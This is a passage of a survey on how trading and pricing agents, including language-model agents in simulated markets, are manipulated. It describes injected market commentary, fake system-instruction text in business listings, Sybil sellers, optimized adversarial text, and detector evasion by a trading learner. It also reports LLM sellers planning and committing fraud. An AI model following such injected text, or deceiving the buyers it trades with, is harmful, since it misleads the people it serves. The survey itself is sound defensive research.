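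An algorithm can also learn to manipulate prices using only real trades. Suppose every trade moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader that buys one share ten times pays an average of 4.5 cents per share above the starting price. It then sells all ten in a single trade at 10 cents above the starting price, gaining 55 cents before other costs. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) study a less extreme version, in which larger trades move the price more, but less than proportionally. A reinforcement learner found such profitable strategies from limited simulated data, without a model of how trades move prices.

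When random price movement was moderate, this learner outperformed a method that knew the correct model but had to estimate its parameters. The model-based method did better when prices were calmer, and neither could find a profitable manipulation when prices were very volatile.

### Training a learner not to spoof

Byrd used the detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. One multiplies the reward from a profitable sale by 1 minus the detector's score, so a profit of 100 dollars with a score of 0.9 counts as only 10. The other checks each possible action against the recent sequence and makes actions that would raise the score less likely. With the second method, used for the last row of the table, the average score fell to 0.04.

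Byrd concludes that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But nine of the order-book traders still lost about $84,000 a day each, compared with about $1,800 when the agent could not place waiting bids. The agent also earned over 50 times as much as the restricted version. It may have misled order-book traders in a way that did not resemble the detector's training examples. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises. A low score from the detector is therefore weak evidence of honest trading unless other traders' losses also fall.

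### Fooling a trained model

Many trading systems use a model trained in advance that stays fixed while it trades. An adversary can still mislead such a model by changing its inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked models that use a minute of order-book data to predict whether the average price in the book will have risen, fallen or stayed about the same ten seconds later.

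The researchers first gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and the whole minute of data, including what came after its earliest orders. Against a neural network trained on Ford shares, orders worth an average of 24,000 dollars cut accuracy from 37 to 7 per cent and added only 0.4 per cent to the size of the order book. Random orders worth over 2 million dollars lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The attack was much less effective on Nvidia. Its shares cost about 180 dollars at the time, compared with 9 for Ford, so each added share changed the order book more coarsely.

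Goldblum and colleagues then removed both advantages by having the attacker train its own substitute model and use historical data to compute one fixed sequence of orders. The sequence was meant to produce a chosen prediction whatever the market did next. In cases where the victim had correctly predicted something else, the orders changed its prediction to the chosen one 40 per cent of the time for a recurrent neural network and 12 per cent for a linear model. The optimisation also produced patterns that resembled human spoofing. These tests replayed past data, so other traders could not react to the orders, and the victims were only slightly more accurate than random guessing before the attack.

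In simulated markets that react to orders, attackers have done substantial damage but lost money themselves. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) assumes that the attacker sees only the public order book and must train a substitute model. The attacker's orders cut a market maker's average profit to 67 per cent of its normal level, but random orders cut it to 71 per cent, so most of the damage did not depend on how the orders were designed. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average.

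In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an attacker that saw its victims' inputs and decisions but not their code or weights. Its training reward also used the probabilities that the victims assigned to their actions, which a rival would not normally see. The attack cut three trading agents' returns by an average of 88, 74 and 67 per cent, while the attacker lost 17, 26 and 40 per cent of its own portfolio, respectively. Ataiefard and Hemmati compare these percentages directly and conclude that the attack is cheap, but losing 40 per cent of a portfolio can cost far more than losing 67 per cent of its returns. Such an attacker would need another reason to harm the victim, such as a separate bet on the price.

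An attacker with access to the victim's data feed can change the data without placing orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) shows that small changes of this kind can fool three different prediction models, whether or not the attacker knows how they work. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) notes that models designed to follow patterns over time tend to amplify small changes to the order book.

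*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) trains a market maker against an adversary that sets market conditions, in a simulation where orders arrive in clusters and trades move prices. This prepares the market maker for unfavourable markets but doesn't test it against an opponent that places false orders.

### The Sarao case

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Wang and Wellman, Sarao allegedly used an automated program to place about $200 million worth of orders that bet on a falling market. The program replaced or modified the orders 19,000 times before cancelling them. This happened before the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, blamed his trading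 for significant order imbalances, although later research questioned whether it caused the crash.

The regulator also alleged that many market participants rely on the relative numbers of buy and sell orders when they trade. The order-book traders in the simulations have the same weakness. But the allegation covers people and fixed trading rules as well as learning algorithms, and the regulator did not identify which of them the orders misled. It accused Sarao of using his program to manipulate the market and did not suggest that the program had learned to spoof by itself, as Byrd's did.

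## Attacks on language-model agents in simulated markets

False orders mislead trading programs by changing the numbers those programs read. An adversary can also use words to mislead a language-model agent, which sends a text description of its situation to a large language model and acts on the reply. A pricing agent might receive a list of recent prices, its own profits and a line of market news, and answer with a price. Anyone who supplies part of that text can try to influence the answer. The model usually stays fixed during play, so the agent can learn only from the history in the text. Learning this way does not establish whether the agent behaves like a no-regret learner.

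Researchers have tested these attacks in simulations with invented goods and money, so the results cannot show how common the attacks are in real markets. Real markets run by language-model agents were still new in early 2026. *SoK*, a survey of the security risks by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes most systems for payments between agents as drafts, new announcements or early deployments. The most mature, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, was already live. The newest models in the experiments below are Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, and most of the others date from 2023 to 2025.

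### Editing a rival's market report

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied a firm that can edit the market report its rival's pricing agent reads. The firm might do this through an intermediary that formats price data or supplies commentary. It cannot see the rival's model or its owner's instructions, and its edits never tell the agent what to do. Lee and Park tried three kinds of edit:

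- **Format:** a competitor's price of 1.47 appears as "147 cents", in words, or with a note comparing it to the market average.
- **Order:** the firms appear in a different order.
- **Tone:** the report gains one sentence of commentary, such as a remark that the market is stagnating and demand is weakening.

In the simulated market, each unit costs $1 to supply and firms choose their prices simultaneously. If two firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1's share of potential customers is

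q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)].

This is logit demand, the softmax formula applied to buyers. The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing. The cheaper firm sells more, but the dearer one keeps some customers. At the Nash equilibrium both firms charge about $1.47 and earn 0.223 per potential customer. If they colluded, they would charge $1.92 and earn 0.337. Lee and Park place the firms' average profit on a scale between these two outcomes:

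index = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223).

An index of 0 means the firms earned the Nash profit, and 1 means they earned the collusive profit. Zero profit corresponds to an index of about −1.95, so a lower index means the firms lost money on average.

Each simulation lasted 300 rounds, and the index uses profits from the last 50. Lee and Park ran most conditions five times. The agents saw the last five rounds of prices and their own profits, as well as the demand formula with all its constants. Demand never changed, so the remark about weakening demand contained no useful information.

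### The effect of one gloomy sentence

Lee and Park tested nine models with publicly available weights and three proprietary ones. The table shows the results for two-firm markets in which one firm's report contained the gloomy sentence. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Index without attack | Index with gloomy sentence | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 3.69 |
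| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | 2.76 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −1.08 | −3.78 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 2.49 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | 1.88 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | 0.04 |

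The result for Gemma-2 9B is the same as if both firms had charged about 57 cents for a product that costs them a dollar. The simulation's minimum price was 50 cents.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. Among the Qwen models, the effect rose from 0.72 at 7B to 1.39 at 14B before falling, and the 70B Llama model still lost 1.88. Gemma-2 27B hardly reacted, but this can be misleading because its firms were earning almost nothing before the attack. Size may, however, affect whether models end up selling at a loss. The four smallest did, while all the others stopped at roughly zero profit or better.

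The same sentence can have opposite effects on different models. A remark that demand was steady cut GPT-4o mini's index from 0.59 to −1.89 and GPT-4o's only from 0.61 to 0.22, but it raised Qwen-2.5 7B's by 1.12. An attacker that doesn't know which model its rival uses may therefore get an unwanted result.

Lee and Park tested whether the content of the sentence mattered by inserting neutral sentences in the same place for three of the small models. The neutral sentences produced no statistically significant change from the unedited report in any of the nine comparisons. The gloomy sentence left the index between 1.1 and 4.3 lower than the neutral sentences did. Lee and Park also ran a simple program that computes its best price from the demand formula. Its index stayed at zero, but the program could not have reacted because it doesn't read commentary.

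The evidence on format and order is much weaker. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1 8B's index rose by an average of 1.28 with format changes and 0.99 with order changes. But its index without any attack was −1.19 in that experiment and +0.79 in the later control runs, which had the same stated settings. Both increases would become decreases if measured against the later figure. One of the order changes also leaves a two-firm report unchanged, yet under it Qwen-2.5 7B's index differed from its normal level by 0.30, enough to pass the usual significance test. Small changes in the index are therefore weak evidence that an attack had an effect. The gloomy sentence had a large effect on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B in both sets of runs: 2.76 and 3.88 for the first, 3.69 and 4.34 for the second.

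### Price cuts by firms nobody attacked

The gloomy sentence also led firms with unedited reports to cut their prices. In two-firm markets, the other firm's price change was 83 to 99 per cent as large as the target's. In three-firm markets, the range was 65 to 99 per cent.

The agents that were not attacked matched the target's price cuts more closely than sound pricing would justify, in some cases going below cost. By Lee and Park's formulas, a firm's best response to a small price cut would be to match about 42 per cent of it in a two-firm market and 18 per cent in a three-firm one. If the target dropped its price to 57 cents, its rival's best response would be about $1.27, which still earns a small profit.

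The attack is therefore a poor way to make money in this market. A firm that competes on price gains when its rival charges more, and the gloomy sentence makes the rival charge less. Even if the attacker best-responded to the 57-cent price, its profit would fall from 0.223 to about 0.015. Buyers would benefit from the lower prices. The attacker could gain if the losses drove its rival out of business, as in predatory pricing, but no firm can leave the simulated market. An edit that reliably raised the rival's price would help the attacker more.

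### Text cleaning and price limits

Lee and Park tested two defences, each applied only to the target. The first cleans the market report before the agent reads it. It deletes any line labelled as a market signal, strips dollar signs and some added notes, and converts cents to dollars. The second tells the agent to keep its price between $1.00 and $2.50, at or above cost, and within 15 per cent of its last price. Software then enforces these limits whatever the agent answers.

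Cleaning removes the gloomy sentence. With it, the index for the four smallest models ended between 0.34 and 0.98 away from its level without an attack. The agent was reading almost the same report as it would without an attack, so most of this gap is probably variation between runs. For GPT-4o, cleaning raised the index from −1.88 to 0.08, about 0.53 below its level without an attack. But the filter identifies commentary by its label, so it would miss the same remark elsewhere in the report. In a market where demand does change, it would also delete useful news.

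Price limits stop the target from selling below cost but leave most of the distortion in place. Lee and Park write that cleaning brought all four small models closer to their normal index than price limits did, but in their own figures this holds only for Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The comparison is also misleading because price limits change the agents' behaviour even without an attack. A later set of runs gives a fairer test by including markets with price limits but no attack.

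| Model | No limits: normal, attacked | Distortion | With limits: normal, attacked | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79, −2.89 | 3.67 | 0.57, −1.71 | 2.28 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43, −3.95 | 4.38 | 0.90, −1.90 | 2.80 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.52, −2.37 | 0.84 | 0.84, −1.82 | 2.67 |

With limits in place, Qwen-2.5 7B's market was far more profitable without an attack, but the gloomy sentence pushed the index below its level with neither limits nor an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse under attack with the limits (an index of −1.09) than without them (−0.41). Lee and Park also wrote three sentences meant to undermine the limits, but none did more damage than the original sentence.

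An owner with access to the model's internal activity could try to detect the attack instead. In four small models, simple classifiers trained on that activity perfectly separated attacked reports from normal ones in all eleven cases tested. However, the classifiers had seen the same edits in training, and they detect only that the report has changed, so they cannot distinguish a rival's false remark from honest news.

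### Persuading a shopping agent

Businesses can also aim false text at buying agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. A customer gains only if the purchase includes every requested item and feature, such as outdoor seating, in which case the payoff is twice the average price of the requested items minus the price paid. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

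In the manipulation tests, a business could put one of five kinds of false text in its description:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and popularity
- warnings that competitors were unsafe
- text posing as a system instruction to choose this business
- a stronger version of that text, which framed competitors as part of an emergency

The last two are prompt injection, an attack in which text that should serve only as information contains commands. Lee and Park's edits contained no commands, so a filter that looks for them would miss the edits.

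Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of the five attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, typically averaging fewer than 1 of 3 possible payments to the dishonest business, though Gemini's average rose to 1.6 in the restaurant market when the business used the stronger fake instruction. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead. Fake instructions often redirected all their payments, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews. Qwen3-14B rarely paid the dishonest business, but it often failed to complete any purchase, so its low score is weak evidence of resistance.

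In Bansal and colleagues' static market, agents do not deal with the same business repeatedly or learn from bad purchases, so the tests measure how an agent reacts to a lie from a business it has not dealt with before. In a market with repeat dealings, a dishonest seller would also have to consider its reputation.

### One seller with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A seller can use this to escape a bad reputation by opening new accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested the attack in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled three, six or nine of the seller identities. These identities all sold cars in poor condition, worth $5,000 to a buyer, and advertised the cars as better.

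Each identity wrote in its own style. Its reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. If that share fell below 0.3, the dishonest agent retired the identity and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time and could buy one or pass. All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times.

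The dishonest agent received less than 5 per cent of sales revenue when it had three false identities, whichever model the buyers used. With nine, it controlled three-quarters of the sellers but received only 10 to 17 per cent of revenue, and buyers using Gemini were the hardest to deceive. Buyers avoided fraud partly by buying less. Purchase attempts fell from about ten a round with three false identities to six with nine, though some of that decline would have happened anyway because the number of honest sellers fell from nine to three.

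Karten and colleagues then gave buyers the usual price range for each quality level and told them to compare prices, descriptions and reputations. With six false identities and Gemini buyers, this cut the dishonest agent's revenue share by about 30 per cent. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to spot the false sellers. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 per cent. However, a very cautious buyer can have a high detection rate while missing many good purchases, and this model bought from honest sellers only 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

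### Disinformation between traders

Agents that talk to each other can also spread lies about third parties. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 traders run by DeepSeek-V3. Each trader makes one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. A trader that makes two units and swaps them fairly has a net gain of 4. A trader that accepts a swap can cheat by taking the goods and delivering nothing.

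Ng and Shen compared eight sets of market rules over 200 rounds. Along the way, they added defectors, which were programmed to always cheat, until there were 16. The best rule was mediation, under which neither side can cheat if both hand the trade to a neutral party. Honest traders earned 1,556 in total under mediation, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk.

Ng and Shen next replaced the crude defectors with adversaries that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, and rewrote the adversaries' instructions five times to make them more harmful. General accusations had little effect, because honest traders could check them against a public record of trades. Under the sixth version, the adversaries mentioned real trades and added uncheckable claims about the traders' motives. They also flooded honest traders with offers they did not intend to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trade between honest agents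 was 28.5 per cent lower than it had been with the crude defectors. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 1,350, a loss of 13.3 per cent.

That loss is measured against a market that already contained crude defectors, so it does not include the harm those defectors did. The first version of the adversary's instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, which Ng and Shen suggest was because the extra traders made trading partners easier to find. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is hard to say how much of either is chance.

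Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", since honest traders kept earning in every round. They define robustness by comparison with a market without such a rule under the same attack. But they compare mediation's results under the sixth attack with the other rules' results against crude defectors. The experiment therefore shows that trade survived these adversaries, but not how much mediation contributed.

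### Knowing one model in a group

Ng and Shen's adversaries ran on the same model as their victims, which may have helped them find lies that worked. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much knowing the victim's model helps an attacker. They studied groups of models that debate a question and settle on a joint answer. The attacker optimises a short piece of text on models it can examine, then adds it to the question to try to make the group agree on a wrong answer.

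They compared an attacker that knows none of the group's models, one that knows a single model, and one that knows them all. The attacker succeeded more often when it knew more of the models, but knowing only some of them could help nearly as much as knowing them all or hardly at all, depending on the unknown model. An attacker that optimised its text on Qwen2 7B misled a pair of Qwen2 agents 98.6 per cent of the time. When an unknown model replaced one of the pair, the success rate was 96.5 per cent with Llama-3 8B but only 7.6 per cent with Vicuna 7B.

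The attacker can prepare for partners it does not know by simulating a stubborn opponent in the debate. With Llama-2 7B as the unknown partner, this raised the success rate from 26 to 58 per cent. Larger groups that decided by majority vote were generally harder to mislead when the attacker knew only one member. Most of the models were small, and none of the tasks involved market decisions; the main one was judging whether a request was harmful.

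These attackers need to examine a model's internal calculations, which a competitor normally cannot do with a proprietary model. Lee and Park's attacker needed only a fixed sentence and access to the market report. It would still benefit from knowing which model its rival uses, because it could first test many sentences on its own copy of that model.

### Failures without an attacker

Some market failures in these experiments involved no adversary. In another part of Agent Bazaar, five firms sold the same good for 365 simulated days, and each customer bought from the cheapest of the firms it compared. When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, because they kept undercutting each other until they were selling below cost. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. None of the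 firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed.

Instructions to hold prices above cost helped when customers compared few firms. But when customers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even if all the firms had those instructions. Most of the open models in Lee and Park's study also priced well below the Nash level before anyone edited their reports. A price collapse is therefore not evidence of an attack.

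The shopping agents had a different weakness, a bias towards the first offer they received. In tests where three offers arrived in turn, they chose the first 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this makes a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Businesses did not cause this bias, but one that knew of it could win customers by answering first.

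Agents can also cheat each other without being told to. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. Prices were fixed. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality item when it described them honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller.

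All the sellers said they would cheat near the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and about 63 per cent planned to start again under a new identity. These answers are weaker evidence than actual sales, since the questions may have suggested the idea. But the sellers did cheat, and an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales (13 per cent) were counterfeit.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge a warranted item and receives the deposit if the claim was false. With a deposit of $8, a seller caught selling a low-quality item as high-quality loses $2 instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge more than a quarter of fraudulent items, this fraud earns sellers less than honestly selling high-quality items. With warrants, counterfeit sales fell to 14.0 out of 462, or 3 per cent, and both buyers and sellers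 earned more.

Warrants sometimes made less difference. In further runs, sellers could message each other, and Lei and colleagues planted news of financial trouble among them. Counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without when the news was of a price war, but warrants eliminated counterfeits when the news was of higher platform fees.

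## Which results apply to deployed AI agents

The theorems on steering, exploration leaks and poisoned payoffs describe learners that follow a stated rule in a game that never changes. Neither of the two main kinds of deployed agent fully matches this description. Bidding and pricing software updates numbers by a rule. A language-model agent adapts through its prompt, the notes it keeps between sessions, and retraining by its developer.

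### What the theorems assume

Steering by play, exploration leaks and payoff poisoning all require a target that keeps learning, such as software that adjusts its bids all day. If firm 1 in the two-firm market stopped updating its base output, firm 2 could copy its coin tosses forever without changing that output. Mapping a rival's prices requires a target that does not change during the attack. False orders or false news can mislead even an agent that never learns. The language-model pricing agents that Lee and Park tested saw only five past rounds, so an adversary could not build up 5,000 rounds of credit with them as it does in the Up/Down game. It would have to work in short cycles, like those that Ahmadi and colleagues use against learners with limited memory.

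An adversary that wants to earn more than the Stackelberg value also needs to predict how the target updates, and outsiders know little about the rules firms use. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite estimates that algorithms helped price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, and that more than 130 companies offered 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. They see no evidence that Q-learning, the method in most research on algorithmic collusion, is widespread among sellers. They consider bandit algorithms more realistic, and some, including Exp3, are mean-based. Owners may have little reason to avoid predictable rules. Hartline notes that choosing the action with the best record so far is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so tests under steady conditions would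 not reveal that an adversary can exploit this rule.

Whether an attack works also depends on the game. The method in *Optimism as a Vulnerability* targets learners that use UCB, a bandit rule that gives a larger bonus to actions the learner has tried less often. The method cannot work if one action is best for the learner whatever the adversary does, because the adversary then cannot make any other action better.

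Most of the theorems describe what happens over many rounds. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 10,000 rounds take about ten weeks, and a patient adversary could easily wait that long. But the 220,000 rounds that a two-action learner needed for a useful swap-regret guarantee would take about four years. In experiments, language-model agents have mostly played far shorter games, partly because an agent that rereads its whole history each round must process a total amount of text that grows with the square of the number of rounds.

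The attacks also differ in the access they need. Exploration leaks and payoff poisoning require access to the victim's random draws or its profit reports. Attacks on language-model agents can need much less. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies trading agents that read news and social media, with an attacker who can only plant information where the agent will read it. The attacker has no capital, cannot compromise the big news agencies, and knows nothing about the agent's prompt, model or weights.

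The leak and poisoning theorems assume a strongly monotone game, which has a single equilibrium. A seller that does not know its demand curve cannot check whether its market meets this condition. Without this condition, a leak still biases the victim's slope estimate by the same formula, and Tang and colleagues show that the formula also holds for one victim among many players. But the theorems no longer predict where play will end up. They also assume that the victim follows a slope-based update rule, and nobody has established that a language-model agent does.

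### Bidders with budgets

Nearly all these results treat each round as a new copy of the same game, but advertisers have budgets, so what they spend today limits what they can do tomorrow. They commonly handle this by pacing, or bidding a multiple λ of what an item is worth to them. A proportional controller lowers λ after overspending and raises it after underspending, in proportion to how far spending missed its target, so an opponent that knows the rule can predict every adjustment.

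Even so, *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) proves that this controller resists steering in repeated second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The paper's benchmark, the budgeted Stackelberg value, allows the opponent two phases instead of one fixed strategy. This change was needed because an opponent with its own budget can gain by overspending in one phase and saving in another, even against a learner that best-responds instantly. Against the controller, the opponent can exceed this value by at most order T^(2/3) over T auctions. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million auctions, or 0.01 per auction.

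The proof requires that item values be independent from round to round and that the learner's nonzero values never be tiny compared with the opponent's. Values in whole pennies with an upper limit meet the second condition. Without that condition, the opponent can exploit the periods when λ is still adjusting, and its extra gain can grow almost in proportion to time. The result also depends on the auction format, since Fikioris and colleagues report that no deterministic learner is robust in general games with budgets.

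A bidder that can resist one opponent may still have high regret. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) studies second-price auctions in which every bidder uses pacing to meet a budget or a target return on its spending. It proves that no efficient method can guarantee every bidder low regret within these limits, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable can be solved efficiently. This holds even if the platform coordinates all the pacing multipliers. In simulations with three bidders and two families of widely used pacing algorithms, the multipliers cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. No bidder was trying to harm another, so high regret in an advertising account is not evidence of manipulation.

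### The regret of real advertisers

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) estimated advertisers' regret using data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. Regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser. The data include bids, clicks and costs but not that value, so they looked for the value that makes the advertiser's regret as small as possible.

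Suppose an advertiser's changing bids brought 100 clicks in a week for $50. A fixed higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $62, and a fixed lower bid 80 clicks for $34. The higher bid would have added 20 clicks at 60 cents each, so the advertiser should have bid higher if a click is worth more than that. The lower bid would have saved 80 cents for each of the 20 clicks lost, so the advertiser should have bid lower if a click is worth less than that. The advertiser therefore has some regret whatever a click is worth. The relative shortfall is smallest, at 9 per cent, if a click is worth 70 cents, in which case the advertiser gained $20 and either fixed bid would have gained $22.

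Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to nine accounts in one industry over one week. Bids in these accounts changed as often as several times an hour, which suggests that software was setting them. In each account, about 30 per cent of the listings had a shortfall of almost zero or did better than any fixed bid. The other 70 per cent had shortfalls spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. The average shortfall was therefore about 14 per cent, which is high for a no-regret learner that has finished learning. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the listings with large shortfalls were still learning.

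The method picks the value per click that gives the advertiser the lowest regret, so true regret could be higher. It could also be lower, because the method assumes that a click's value stays constant all week. One week of data cannot show whether regret would eventually vanish.

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested whether the no-regret assumption helps predict bids. On data from the same marketplace, models based on this assumption predicted bids about as well as standard machine learning when conditions stayed similar, and significantly better when conditions changed. An adversary with such data could use the same models to forecast how a bidder would respond to a new tactic, but a competitor would rarely have the platform's records.

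Neither study tested whether anyone could exploit these bidders. According to Yang and colleagues, a large and growing share of advertisers delegate bidding to automated agents, many supplied by the platform. Regret measured in accounts from 2015 is therefore weak evidence about current bidding agents.

### The regret of language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret in GPT-4 and other models of that period. In the main tests, a model chose probabilities for two actions each round after reading the losses for both actions in every earlier round. Its regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of rounds on most sequences of losses and in most repeated games between models. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms.

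This evidence is weaker than a no-regret theorem. One of the two statistical tests checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds, so a learner could pass it even if its average regret levels off above zero. In 500-round runs with random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85 when it saw only each action's total loss, compared with T^0.6 for follow-the-regularized-leader. At these rates, doubling the number of rounds, T, would multiply the model's regret by about 1.8 and the algorithm's by 1.5.

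GPT-4 did worse against an opponent that reacted to it. After the model announced its probabilities, the opponent assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and nothing to the other. A model that puts 70 per cent on one action every round therefore loses 7 a round on average. The two actions' losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average, and the model's regret grows by at least 2 a round. To keep regret low, the model must stay close to an even split. In 20 runs each, Park and colleagues could not rule out regret that grew in proportion to time for either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The same was true when the better action alternated, with some noise. The opponent gained nothing from the model's losses, so the test measures how easily the model can be harmed, not how much a rival could gain.

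Park and colleagues also propose a training objective that rewards low regret directly, and small models trained with it handled both sequences. In the simplest models, this training can produce an algorithm from the follow-the-regularized-leader family, which includes the softmax rule. An adversary can steer that rule, so lower regret could come with more predictable behaviour.

### How the history is written

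A language-model agent's learning also depends on how its history of play is presented to it. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tests eight ways of presenting that history to 18 GPT-4o agents choosing routes over 40 rounds. The history was either a full chat transcript, including the agent's own reasoning, or a compact list of results. It included either payoffs or regret, and either everyone's routes or only the agent's own.

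One of the two games had three routes, and the one over a bridge was always the best individual choice. An agent that took another route had a regret of 20 + 10n points, where n is the number of agents on that route, including itself. The table uses this formula and the average number of agents on each route to calculate the lowest the regret could have been.

| History shown to each agent | Agents on the bridge, out of 18 | Minimum average regret per round |
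|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 64 |
| Compact list, payoffs, everyone's routes | 10.9 | 22 |
| Transcript, regret, own routes only | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Compact list, regret, own routes only | 17.7 | 0.5 |

The same model in the same game can thus look like a poor learner or an excellent one. For comparison, the average number on the bridge was 13.8 with Exp3 agents and 14.8 with human subjects in an earlier experiment. Goodyear and colleagues describe regret with compact histories as near zero in this game, but that does not fit the second row. In the game with two routes, compact histories cut regret by a factor of four to five.

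Park and colleagues found the opposite on one hostile sequence, in which the better action alternated for a while and then stopped changing. GPT-4 did very well with the full record and much worse with a summary. But their summary kept only the total for each action, which hid the pattern, while Goodyear and colleagues' compact list kept every round in order.

Another drawback of totals is that, in a fixed game, they depend only on how often the opponent has played each action. An agent with fixed weights that sees only these totals is therefore a count-based learner of the kind that Ahmadi and colleagues show how to deceive. Shortening the prompt to totals makes the agent easier to plan against, although the adversary would still have to find out how the model responds to each set of totals, perhaps by querying its own copy of the model.

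### Regret when the opponent reacts

Even a reliable measurement of low regret would be weak evidence of how well an agent handles an opponent that responds to it. Ordinary regret holds the opponent's record fixed, so it gives these results for firm 1 in the two-firm market.

| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Firm 1 earns per day | Firm 1's regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90 | 101.25 | 0 |
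| 60 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 | 202.5 | 25.3 |
| 90 | 45 | 202.5 | 25.3 |

Firm 1 has regret only in the two cases where it earns the most. In both, its regret is the extra profit it would make by switching to 67.5 units, assuming firm 2 stayed at 45. In the first row, firm 2 has committed to a high output and firm 1 has responded by producing less. An auditor would find no regret there, although firm 1 earns little more than half of its profit at the Nash equilibrium.

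*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players that minimise ordinary regret end up always defecting and earn 0.2 a round. Two that play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earn 0.6. Yet tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret, because ordinary regret is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating regardless, in which case defecting would have earned more.

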